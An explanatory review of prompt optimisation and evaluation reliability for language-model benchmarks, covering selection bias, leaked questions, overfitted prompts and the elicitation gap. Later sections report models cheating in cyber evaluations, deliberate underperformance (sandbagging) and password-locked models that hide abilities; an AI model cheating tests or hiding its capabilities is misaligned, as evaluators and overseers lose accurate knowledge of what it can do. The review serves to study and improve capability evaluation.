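On MMLU, a tau of 0.40 means three of the ten pairs of models swapped order, and 0.80 means one did. Sadjoli and colleagues used five MMLU subjects, with 25 training, 91 validation and 833 test questions. Before optimisation, Model C ranked first with 85.95% and Model B second with 85.71%, a gap of two questions. After TextGrad, Model B led, so at least one of the three swaps was between models that were practically tied to begin with.

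OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is an even clearer example of how tau can mislead. After TextGrad optimised the prompts, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2%, a gap of 12 questions out of 500 between the best and the worst. Their order is close to arbitrary, so a tau near zero is unsurprising.

The only big change on that benchmark was Model A's rise from 66.4% to 96.8%. Model A had already scored 97.4% with demonstrations that HELM picked at random, so the rise doesn't show that it needed an optimiser.

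The published results don't show how much the optimisers raised accuracy on MMLU. The table has four MMLU scores per model, but three of the four columns repeat the GSM8K figures exactly. The tau values for MMLU may still be right, since they differ from those for GSM8K, but readers can't check them against the scores.

In one example from the paper, Model E got an abstract algebra question wrong when it gave its answer first and explained it afterwards. With TextGrad's instruction to analyse every option, it worked through both statements in the question before answering and got it right. This looks like the familiar gain from reasoning before answering, although the new prompt still included an instruction to put the answer first.

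MIPRO greatly lowered Model E's MMLU score, and Sadjoli and colleagues explain why in an appendix. The optimised prompt didn't make clear that the demonstrations were only examples, so the model usually answered them before the real question. The scoring program took the first "Answer:" in the reply, so it graded the answer to a demonstration instead. In the example they print, the last "Answer:" was correct, so a rule that takes the last match, like Artificial Analysis', would have marked it correct.

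Tau after TextGrad averaged only 0.23 over eight tasks, which Sadjoli and colleagues take as evidence that optimisation greatly affects rankings. Five of the eight are internal company tasks with between 56 and 158 test items, so a few answers can reorder the models. Sadjoli and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each optimisation only once, so we can't tell how many of the swaps came from lasting differences in how models respond to optimisation rather than chance variation between runs.

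### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have run a test like these two on the leading models of 2026, with a separately optimised prompt for each model and a full multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. The closest is *Beyond the Answer*, in which Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) ran a variant of GEPA on GPQA Diamond and on algebra proofs. All their GPQA scores are multiples of 1/36, so they apparently used 36 questions. The table converts the scores into numbers of correct answers.

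| Model | Simple prompt | Hand-written reasoning prompt | GEPA, first prompt | GEPA, final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

With the final prompt, two models answered one more question correctly than with the simple prompt, and the other two did not improve. Pandey and colleagues conclude that GEPA is highly effective on the model it optimised for, DeepSeek-V3.2, but on GPQA that conclusion rests on one question. The other three models were given DeepSeek's prompt, so their results can't show what optimising a prompt for each of them would have done. Still, three of the models missed only three questions with the simplest prompt, so there was little left to gain.

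Two other papers from November 2026 report similar results. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no gain from four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models across five benchmarks, and warns against spending money on prompt searches when missing knowledge limits the score. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports that optimisation moved GPT-5.5 from 52% to 57% on one set of security reviews and from 61% to 67% on another. With only 40 and 49 cases, neither change exceeds ordinary variation between runs. Security review isn't a knowledge test either, so these results are weak evidence about MMLU or GPQA.

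Optimisers can still help newer models on tasks with plenty of room for improvement. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tried six optimisers on eight models, with three runs each, and tested the prompts on 559 chess puzzles. The models had to choose the best move from a list of legal moves. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. They didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, but 14 of about 43 were significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

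Prompt optimisation raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 33.9%. This was the largest gain, and it moved the model ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which had started at about 32%. Its lead over Muse Spark's best optimised score is about one point, or six puzzles, so a different set of puzzles could reverse their order.

GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing from any of the six optimisers, and one that only adds demonstrations cut its score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Under the original prompt, Luna averaged more than 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark more than 8,000, while Flash Lite averaged about 14. This fits the idea that models already reasoning at length gain less from a better prompt. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini wrote only about 12 tokens per move, and neither improved significantly.

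## Whether the gains hold on unseen questions

A prompt optimiser tries many prompts on its validation questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Part of that score is usually luck, which won't carry over to new questions. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate selection bias, or the winner's curse.

### How much luck a winning score contains

Suppose an optimiser tests 16 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is then 4.6 points.

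The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 4.6 points, the highest-scoring prompt will therefore appear about 8 points better than it is (1.77 × 4.6). On 35 questions, the standard error is 7.7 points, and the highest-scoring prompt will appear about 14 points better than it is.

These numbers are realistic. Aali and colleagues compared 16 candidates using bootstrap few-shot with random search, with only 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro.

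In practice the errors are not independent, because every prompt faces the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all 16 scores go up together, which doesn't make any one prompt look better than another. Only the luck that differs between prompts affects the choice. If r is the correlation between two prompts' marks on the same question, the expected bias is:

1.77 × √(1 − r) × standard error

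With r = 0.5, the bias falls to about 5.7 points on 100 questions and 9.7 points on 35. With r = 0.75, it falls to 4 and 7 points. Romanou and colleagues found that prompts account for about half the variance in most open-weight models, which corresponds to r = 0.5, but their prompts included heavy typos. Candidates from a single optimiser are probably more alike, which would make r higher.

The choice of validation questions can raise or lower every prompt's score together, which can still distort the reported score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes runs of MIPROv2 with 16 validation questions, in which validation scores were 13.8 points too high on average. Most of that error came from the choice of questions, since the starting prompt's score on them was off by between −8 and +17 points. Comparing the winner with the starting prompt on the same questions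 removes this shared error. Having so few questions also made it hard to distinguish between candidates. In some runs, six to nine tied for the best score and MIPROv2 kept the first.

People who write prompts by hand have the same problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias arises whenever researchers compare several options on the same labelled data, whether or not they train anything.

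It is still reasonable to pick the prompt with the best validation score. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that on one set of logic puzzles, choosing among five rewrites at each step led to better test scores than accepting every rewrite. But reporting the validation score as the prompt's accuracy is a mistake, and scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions largely solves the problem. In an experiment with DSPy on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a method based on repeated held-out splits was never off by more than 0.09 points.

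### Six MMLU subjects before and after optimisation

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report the most detailed test on MMLU in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. They optimised a separate prompt for each of six subjects on each of two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5 rewrote each prompt up to three times, using 25 questions per subject, the model's mistakes on them and the correct answers. They used another 25 questions per subject for validation and reserved 66 more for testing.

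The table shows accuracy on the test questions with the original and final prompts, followed by the number of answers that the final prompt changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini | Fixed / broken | GPT-4.1 Mini | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 75.8% → 77.3% | 6 / 5 | 92.4% (unchanged) | 0 / 0 |
| Computer security | 90.9% → 89.4% | 1 / 2 | 87.9% → 90.9% | 3 / 1 |
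| Econometrics | 66.7% → 72.7% | 10 / 6 | 81.8% → 80.3% | 1 / 2 |
| High school biology | 87.9% → 89.4% | 2 / 1 | 87.9% (unchanged) | 0 / 0 |
| Philosophy | 77.3% → 80.3% | 5 / 3 | 80.3% → 86.4% | 4 / 0 |
| Professional law | 52.4% → 54.0% | 7 / 6 | 55.6% → 61.9% | 9 / 5 |
| Average accuracy, total changes | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 / 23 | 81.0% → 83.3% | 17 / 8 |

Before rounding, the average gains are 2.0 and 2.3 points. GPT-4.1 Mini kept its original prompt in two subjects because it already answered at least 95% of the working questions correctly. The law test has only 63 questions because the model provider blocked three.

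The new prompts changed GPT-4o-mini's answers on 54 of 393 questions (13.7%), for a net gain of eight correct answers. They changed fewer than half as many of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers, 25, for a net gain of nine.

Some of the churn could be random variation between runs. In an appendix, Mitra and Mahmud describe running GPT-4o-mini twice with the same prompt on 42 questions from IFBench, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. One result changed, whereas an optimised prompt changed ten. This suggests that new prompts cause most of the churn, but one change in 42 is compatible with a true rate of random changes as high as 12%. Mitra and Mahmud didn't repeat the check on MMLU.

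### The McNemar test

The McNemar test (1947) checks whether a split such as 31 to 23 could easily arise by chance. It uses only the questions whose result changed, 54 in this case. If the two prompts were equally good, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 54 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 31 to 23.

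A quick version of the test uses b for the answers fixed and c for the answers broken:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (8 − 1)² / 54 ≈ 0.91

A result above 3.84 would give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. Here the p-value is about 0.34, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the formula gives (9 − 1)² / 25 = 2.56 and a p-value of about 0.11, so neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance.

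The gains could still be real. The 95% interval for the gain is −1.6 to 5.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 to 4.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. The two models combined had 48 answers fixed and 31 broken, with a p-value of about 0.07, but both models answered the same questions, so this partly double-counts the evidence.

The study was too small to detect gains of this size. At GPT-4o-mini's rate of churn, a study would need about 2,700 test questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points. MMLU has more than enough questions, though running them all would cost more.

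Aali and colleagues had a much larger sample of about 32,000 pairs of answers across six models and seven benchmarks. They used the same statistical test and found that the plain reasoning template and both optimisers' prompts were significantly better than HELM's baseline. Since the optimisers had no access to the test questions, the gain holds on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, although most of it comes from asking the models to reason.

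### How much of a validation gain survives

Mitra and Mahmud also optimised prompts for four benchmarks besides MMLU. In the 17 runs that ended with a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to test questions. The paper's conclusion gives the share as 61%, which doesn't match these averages.

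On MMLU alone, the average gain was 2.9 points on validation questions and 2.6 on test questions, compared with 15.0 and 8.9 on the other benchmarks. The MMLU averages don't show that gains carry over almost in full, because the GPT-4o-mini runs returned the last prompt written, whatever its validation score, and so had little selection bias to begin with. Validation and test gains also differed widely within some subjects. In computer security, GPT-4o-mini gained 8 points on validation questions and lost 1.5 on the test. In professional law, GPT-4.1 Mini gained nothing on validation questions and 6.3 points on the test. With 25 validation questions, one answer changes the score by 4 points.

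The largest gap between validation and test gains came from a legal task, deciding whether evidence was hearsay. GPT-4.1 Mini's validation score rose from 76% to 96%, but its test score rose only from 35 to 36 correct answers out of 49. The new prompt's six-step procedure corrected seven test answers but made six others wrong.

Some drops are too large to be explained only by choosing a prompt that happened to score well on the validation questions. Chen reports an IFBench prompt that scored 96.7% on validation questions and 51.5% on the test. Even picking the best of 20 equally good prompts on just 30 questions would raise the validation score by only about 17 points. Most of the 45-point gap must have another cause, probably that the validation questions were easier or of a different kind.

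The choice of validation questions can matter as much as their number. On competition mathematics, Chen tried two ways of choosing 15 validation questions for Qwen3 8B from a pool of 45. Using the first 15 led to a prompt that scored 73.3% on those questions and 46.0% on the test. Using a random 15 led to a prompt that scored lower in validation, at 66.7%, but higher on the test, at 55.3%. More searching can also reduce test accuracy. On another mathematics benchmark, tripling the number of runs lowered it while raising validation accuracy.

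Separate test questions reveal all of these drops. They help less when the test questions have leaked, the prompt suits the quirks of one benchmark, or the answer key is wrong, because each of these problems can also raise the test score.

### Leaked test questions

Leaking test questions to the optimiser can affect accuracy far more than chance does. Mitra and Mahmud showed this on the hearsay task, using an earlier version of their optimiser and 64 test questions. With the test questions withheld, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4% (47 correct answers). When the optimiser received those questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3% (61 correct answers).

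This is close to a worst case. All 64 questions have yes-or-no answers and concern one legal rule, so a single prompt can cover most of the difficult cases. A single prompt could not do that for the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, but the risk is greater for GPQA Diamond, which has only 198.

Mitra and Mahmud checked whether the final prompts behind their main results shared any eight-word sequences with the benchmark questions. Sixteen of the 19 prompts shared none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true-or-false answer pattern. This check would miss paraphrased questions.

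Copying answers into a prompt doesn't always raise the score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to improve a GPT-5.4 system that writes research reports. Other language models scored the reports from 0 to 1, mainly on whether the citations supported the claims. The score rose by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about unseen topics. GEPA had filled nearly half of the winning prompts with training questions and their answers, which would seem to explain the gap.

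Copied answers do not explain the gap between validation and test gains. When Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on the questions whose answers GEPA had copied, the score rose by only 0.090, hardly more than on unseen topics. They attribute the gap to chance in selecting prompts, given few tasks and noisy scoring. This fits their repeated runs, in which the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160.

The system already got 92% of those answers right without the copied key, so the key could add little. Multiple-choice benchmarks score only the answer, so a copied key should help much more there, as it did on the hearsay task.

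### Prompts that suit one benchmark

Optimisation can also add rules to a prompt that help on only one kind of test. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this prompt distributional overfitting, in which optimisation reduces errors on the training questions but widens the performance gap between those questions and a different set. For a counting task, they contrast a broad rule, to list every item before giving the total, with a narrow one, to count tomatoes as vegetables, which helps only when a question involves tomatoes.

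A narrow rule about tomatoes will also help on the test questions if tomatoes come up as often there as in the questions used to optimise the prompt. Test questions from the same benchmark therefore can't show that the rule is too narrow.

Melcer and colleagues found a prompt that exploited a pattern in the answers to logic puzzles about who is lying. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but a model that answers "unknown" is usually wrong. The prompt, one of their best, told the model never to accept "unknown" too early and falsely claimed that the puzzles always have definite answers. This raised accuracy on separate test questions because "unknown" was rarely right there either. The same instruction would lower accuracy on a set with many unsolvable puzzles. A prompt for a multiple-choice exam could exploit a similar pattern, for example by favouring "all of the above" if that option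 is usually correct when it appears.

Simpler prompts may keep more of their gains on unseen questions. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) optimised prompts that asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether online comments were hate speech. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a long question that listed protected groups and required an intent to cause harm. Its error rate was 8.7% on the training comments but 14.1% on the test comments, practically the same as the 14.5% for a short handwritten question. When the search also favoured natural wording, as measured by a language model, it produced "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test. The test intervals overlap, so the ranking of these prompts is uncertain, and the long question's increase in errors from training to test is more informative than the differences between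 prompts.

Fu and colleagues try to prevent the problem by filtering out narrow rules before they enter the prompt. They report accuracy up to 11.8 points higher than TextGrad's on unfamiliar kinds of question, but the tasks test reasoning more than knowledge.

### Moving a prompt to another task or model

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines which prompt edits help on which tasks. Gong and Wen collected almost 20,000 before-and-after comparisons from runs of MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, with five models including GPT-5.2. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and irrelevant detail.

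On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains about 6 points larger than those of other edits, while edits that added irrelevant detail were associated with gains about 6 points smaller. Both associations reversed on commonsense questions, the task group closest to a knowledge test, where gains were 1.9 points smaller for self-monitoring edits and 3.2 points larger for irrelevant detail.

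Of the 60 combinations of feature and task, only the two results on sequential tasks remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reversal on commonsense questions is therefore tentative. Gong and Wen say that optimised prompts often fail to transfer between tasks and models, but associations between edits and gains are only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would run a finished prompt on a different task or model.

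The direct tests of whether a prompt optimised for one model helps another are very small. Mitra and Mahmud gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini on competition mathematics. It solved 2 of 30 problems with that prompt and 5 with the original, but the optimised prompt hadn't helped GPT-4.1 Mini on the test either. Pandey and colleagues gave DeepSeek's optimised prompt to three other models, and each answered at most one more GPQA Diamond question correctly. Neither result shows how well a prompt that clearly helps one model on MMLU would work for another.

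### Wrong answers in the key

MMLU-Pro's reviewers found 350 wrongly marked questions in MMLU, which is at least 2% of the benchmark. If 2.2% of questions are wrongly marked, a random set of 25 has a 43% chance of containing at least one of them, and a set of 100 has an 89% chance.

An optimiser treats the answer key as correct. If the key is wrong on a question, bootstrapping would discard a correct solution and keep a faulty one that reached the marked letter. An optimiser that rewrites instructions might add a rule that justifies the wrong answer. Fitting isolated errors is unlikely to help on other questions. But if the same error recurred throughout a subject, a prompt that led the model to reproduce it would score higher on the test while making the model's answers worse.

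Melcer and colleagues ran a much harsher version of this experiment, in which they optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet using 30 GPQA questions and replaced every correct answer in the feedback with a wrong one. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, whose answer key they didn't change, was not significantly lower than it was with prompts optimised on correct answers. In a separate experiment, the optimiser went through the wrongly marked questions ten times, and the model still didn't learn to give the wrong answers.

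Their explanation is that optimisers mostly find general instructions, such as to reason before answering or keep within a length limit, and seldom use anything specific to particular questions. Another of their results supports this, since just asking a model to improve the prompt, without showing it any questions, also raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond significantly.

If wrong answers throughout the feedback do so little harm, a 2% error rate should hardly matter to this kind of optimiser. But the main runs could reliably detect only large effects, and wrong answers in the validation set did lower accuracy on an arithmetic task. The experiment also covered only instructions, and an optimiser that puts solved examples in the prompt could copy a wrong answer into it.

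### Choosing the best method by its test score

The winner's curse also affects test scores if researchers keep the test questions away from the optimiser but then use them to choose between optimisers. Suppose they score five equally good prompts on GPQA's 446 questions and report the highest result. At an accuracy of 60%, that result would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about 2.7 points on average if the prompts' errors were independent, or 1.9 points if they were correlated at r = 0.5.

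The objection applies to Aali and colleagues' headline gain of 6%, which compares each model's baseline with its highest average test score under any prompting method. That comparison gives a gain of 6.1 points, while using the plain reasoning template for every model gives 5.7. Choosing the method by test score therefore adds at most about 0.4 points, and part of that may be a real improvement, since some models may do better with one method than another. The bias is small because averaging over seven benchmarks removes most of the luck. It can be much larger in a model's best score on a single benchmark.

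Chen's MMLU scores of 55.9% and 54.1% have the same problem. Each is the best test score among five finished prompts, averaged over three runs. Chen acknowledges that this inflates the scores but argues that the comparison is unaffected because both methods got the same treatment. That holds only if the prompts' scores vary equally under both methods, because taking the best of five favours the method with more variable scores, even if its average is no higher.

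## The elicitation gap: what a low score does not show

Selection bias makes a prompt look better than it is. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by testing it with a prompt that suits it badly and concluding that it lacks an ability. They try to prevent this through elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, settings, tools or training so that a test measures what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as better prompts, internet access, choosing the best of several replies, and agent scaffolds (software that lets a model work in repeated steps).

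The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the performance that better elicitation would bring out:

gap(M, P) = (highest S(M, Q) over all reasonable set-ups Q) − S(M, P)

Both scores here are true accuracies, so a lucky validation score doesn't widen the gap. The gap also depends on which set-ups the evaluator allows, and allowing tools or fine-tuning as well as prompts can widen it but not narrow it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the similar term "publication elicitation gap" for a different problem, which is that published papers often test weaker systems than their readers assume.

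### Three models that score 40%

Suppose three invented models each score 40% on the same four-option test:

- **Model A** picks the right letter on 80% of the questions, but the scoring program can read only half of its replies: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.
- **Model B** has to answer immediately. It gets 20% of the questions right that way and guesses on the rest: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If it could write out its working, it would score 80%.
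- **Model C** knows the facts for 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest, which also gives 40%. Written reasoning doesn't help, because it has never learned the missing facts.

If we count only gains from changing the prompt, the elicitation gap is 40 points for A and B and zero for C. Web access would raise C's score too, but the extra knowledge would come from the web.

Measuring prompt sensitivity would not reveal these gaps. B would score about 40% on each of a dozen templates that all require an immediate answer, so it would look stable. A model can also be highly sensitive to prompts and have no gap, if the evaluator happened to use its best prompt.

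Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the elicitation gap. The 95% interval around a score of 40% is about 3 points either way on 1,000 questions and 0.3 points on 100,000, but B's gap is still 40 points.

### The argument against inferring inability

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score shows what a model did under one set-up.
2. Other set-ups may bring out better performance.
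3. Users may find those set-ups.
4. Therefore, a low score alone does not establish that the model is unable to do the task.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a score, which always measures a model together with a prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single words, a reasonable prompt could ask for the work of a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

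Premise 2 is hard to deny because it requires only that other set-ups may be better. We have to measure how much better they are, and Aali and colleagues found that this varies by model.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on who the users are. A prompt search costs a few dollars, which almost anyone can afford, but it needs sample questions with known answers. Someone with a single difficult question has no answer key for it, though they could optimise a prompt on public questions and reuse it. Larger improvements can also be cheap. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, some techniques applied after training improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, at less than 1% of the cost.

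An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives less reason to expect that users can greatly improve a model's performance. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and 50 GPQA Diamond questions with web access. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

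So most of the improvement came from the developer's training, and outsiders added little. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting might have narrowed the 26-point difference. Two popular agent programs of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent. Outsiders can easily make a model perform worse without meaning to, which is another reason not to trust a single low score.

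A low score alone does not show that a model lacks an ability. However, a low score after serious attempts to raise it is much better evidence of inability than a low score from the first prompt someone tried.

### When a high score misleads

High scores may be no more trustworthy than low ones. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate a model's ability.

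Guessing is the easiest problem to correct. If a model knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is:

S = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4S − 1)/3

A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. The formula is approximate for real models because they can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

Leaked questions are hard to detect because a model that has memorised the answers looks like one that knows the subject. An overfitted prompt can exploit a pattern in one benchmark, as Melcer and colleagues' logic-puzzle prompt did. Models also cheat on tests that let them use tools. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

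A high score can also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison in which the same model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. The 80% is a valid result for the model with that scaffold, but a buyer can't infer from it how the model would perform with a different one.

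Because of this objection, evaluators need to check a high score before treating it as proof of ability, but a low score still doesn't prove inability. Once they have ruled out guessing, leaks and cheating, a high score proves that at least one set-up works. No similar checks can turn a low score into proof that no set-up works.

### A score just below a threshold

Whether a score is too high or too low matters most when a developer uses it to decide how to handle a model. Some developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards or hold back a release. If a test underestimates a model that has reached a threshold, the developer may not take these precautions.

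In a hypothetical case, a developer will restrict any model that scores 70% or more on 2,000 four-option questions about hazardous chemistry. A new model answers 1,340 correctly, or 67%. The 95% interval runs from 64.9% to 69.1%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A better prompt would have to raise the score by three percentage points to reach the threshold.

Whether that is plausible depends on what the tested prompt already asked for. If it asked only for a letter, adding a request for reasoning might bring the 4.8 points that Aali and colleagues measured on average, for a score of 71.8%. If it already asked for reasoning, the 0.1 points they measured for the search would give 67.1%. A score of 67% is therefore fairly reassuring if the prompt already asked for reasoning, but a near miss if it asked only for a letter. A particular model may differ from these averages,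 so the developer should run the reasoning prompt, which takes one more pass through the questions.

METR's 2024 report recommends a safety margin for gains that nobody has found yet. With a five-point margin, the developer would act at 65% instead of 70%, and the model in the example would get its safeguards. But the developer would also restrict models that no prompt could have lifted to 70%. The right size for the margin depends on how much elicitation the evaluator has already done and how bad a missed danger would be.

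How much elicitation is enough also depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that names prompt optimisation, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods and ties the effort to the resources of the people in its threat scenarios. The assessment gives this part of the policy 75%, partly because the policy doesn't specify those resources. This is a serious omission, because a developer can't tell whether it has done enough elicitation without knowing whether to expect a student or a state laboratory.

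Decisions about a model's risk rarely rest on one number. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement over its predecessor when it considered the risks from automated AI research and from models that copy themselves and operate without permission. METR also took into account that there had been no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture or training.

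### Prompting and fine-tuning on hidden abilities

Elicitation methods are hard to compare on ordinary models because nobody knows the models' true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding a known ability. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

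The natural measure of success is the share recovered:

(score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

For example, if a model scores 30% without the password, 60% with it and 57% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 27 of the 30 points, or 90%.

The table summarises the findings of Greenblatt and colleagues. Reinforcement learning here means training the model on its own replies, using only a judgement of which are good.

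| Method | Task | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few good answers | Code and mathematics | Nearly all |
| Fine-tuning on a few hundred good answers | MMLU | Nearly all |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Criticising code | Well short of the level with the password |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Various | Part, often far from all |
| Reinforcement learning | Code and criticising code | Most, if the model starts well enough |
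| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Less, because the locked model found few right answers to learn from |

MMLU needed far more examples than writing code did. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single answer letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to have retaught the models the knowledge they needed for MMLU. The researchers tested them on about 3,000 questions held out of training, and a few hundred training examples can't contain the facts needed for all of them. Fine-tuning on one group of subjects usually restored performance in others too, though less evenly than in mathematics. Ordinary models have no password to show what they already knew, so it is much harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed knowledge or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes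 a formal framework for separating the two.

These experiments don't show that fine-tuning beats a well-optimised prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test prompting, and they say their models are poorly suited to such a test because they made no special effort to protect the models against clever prompts. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), both prompting and further training easily unlock the abilities of password-locked models. The paper argues that a method may therefore succeed on such models mainly because the lock is weak.

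*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover than its own fine-tuning results suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in small models trained on a toy task. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

Models can underperform deliberately, in which case an ordinary test will understate what they can do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used two test models that Hofstätter and colleagues built in 2025, one of them password-locked. It reports that information from inside a model improved existing methods, both those that change only the model's input and those that change its weights. Both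 kinds of method therefore still had room to improve in 2026.

The choice of method often depends on how people can access the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a test that uses only prompts may miss abilities that users could bring out by fine-tuning. When a model is available only through a company's interface, prompting is closer to what most users can do.

### Knowledge questions and tasks that use tools

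On multiple-choice tests, most of the gap researchers have found comes from unreadable answers and missing reasoning. Both are easy to fix, and neither matters much for the strongest models. A model can fail in more ways on tasks that use tools, because it can also run out of time, lose track of its plan or lack a program it needs.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the part of the gap due to limits on how much text a model may process. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table compares each benchmark's usual limit with a larger one.

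| Benchmark | Tools | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | No | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Yes | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Yes | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Yes | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
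| HealthBench (medical conversations) | No | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tool use doesn't predict the gain by itself. One of the two largest gains came on knowledge questions without tools, and two of the smallest came on software tasks with tools. But the software benchmarks already had large budgets, which less than doubled. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so each problem counts for more than 8 percentage points.

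The result for Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence about MMLU or GPQA. McFadyen and colleagues removed its multiple-choice questions and let the models submit many answers, counting a question as solved if any answer was right. Under that rule, a model could score 100% on a four-option test by submitting A, B, C and D in turn. The gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they weren't. Even the 8.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a user who doesn't know the answer, since they can't be sure which submission to believe.

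The gap can be much larger on long tasks. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be before a model's chance of success falls below 80%, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. Increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised this estimate for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI points out that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound.

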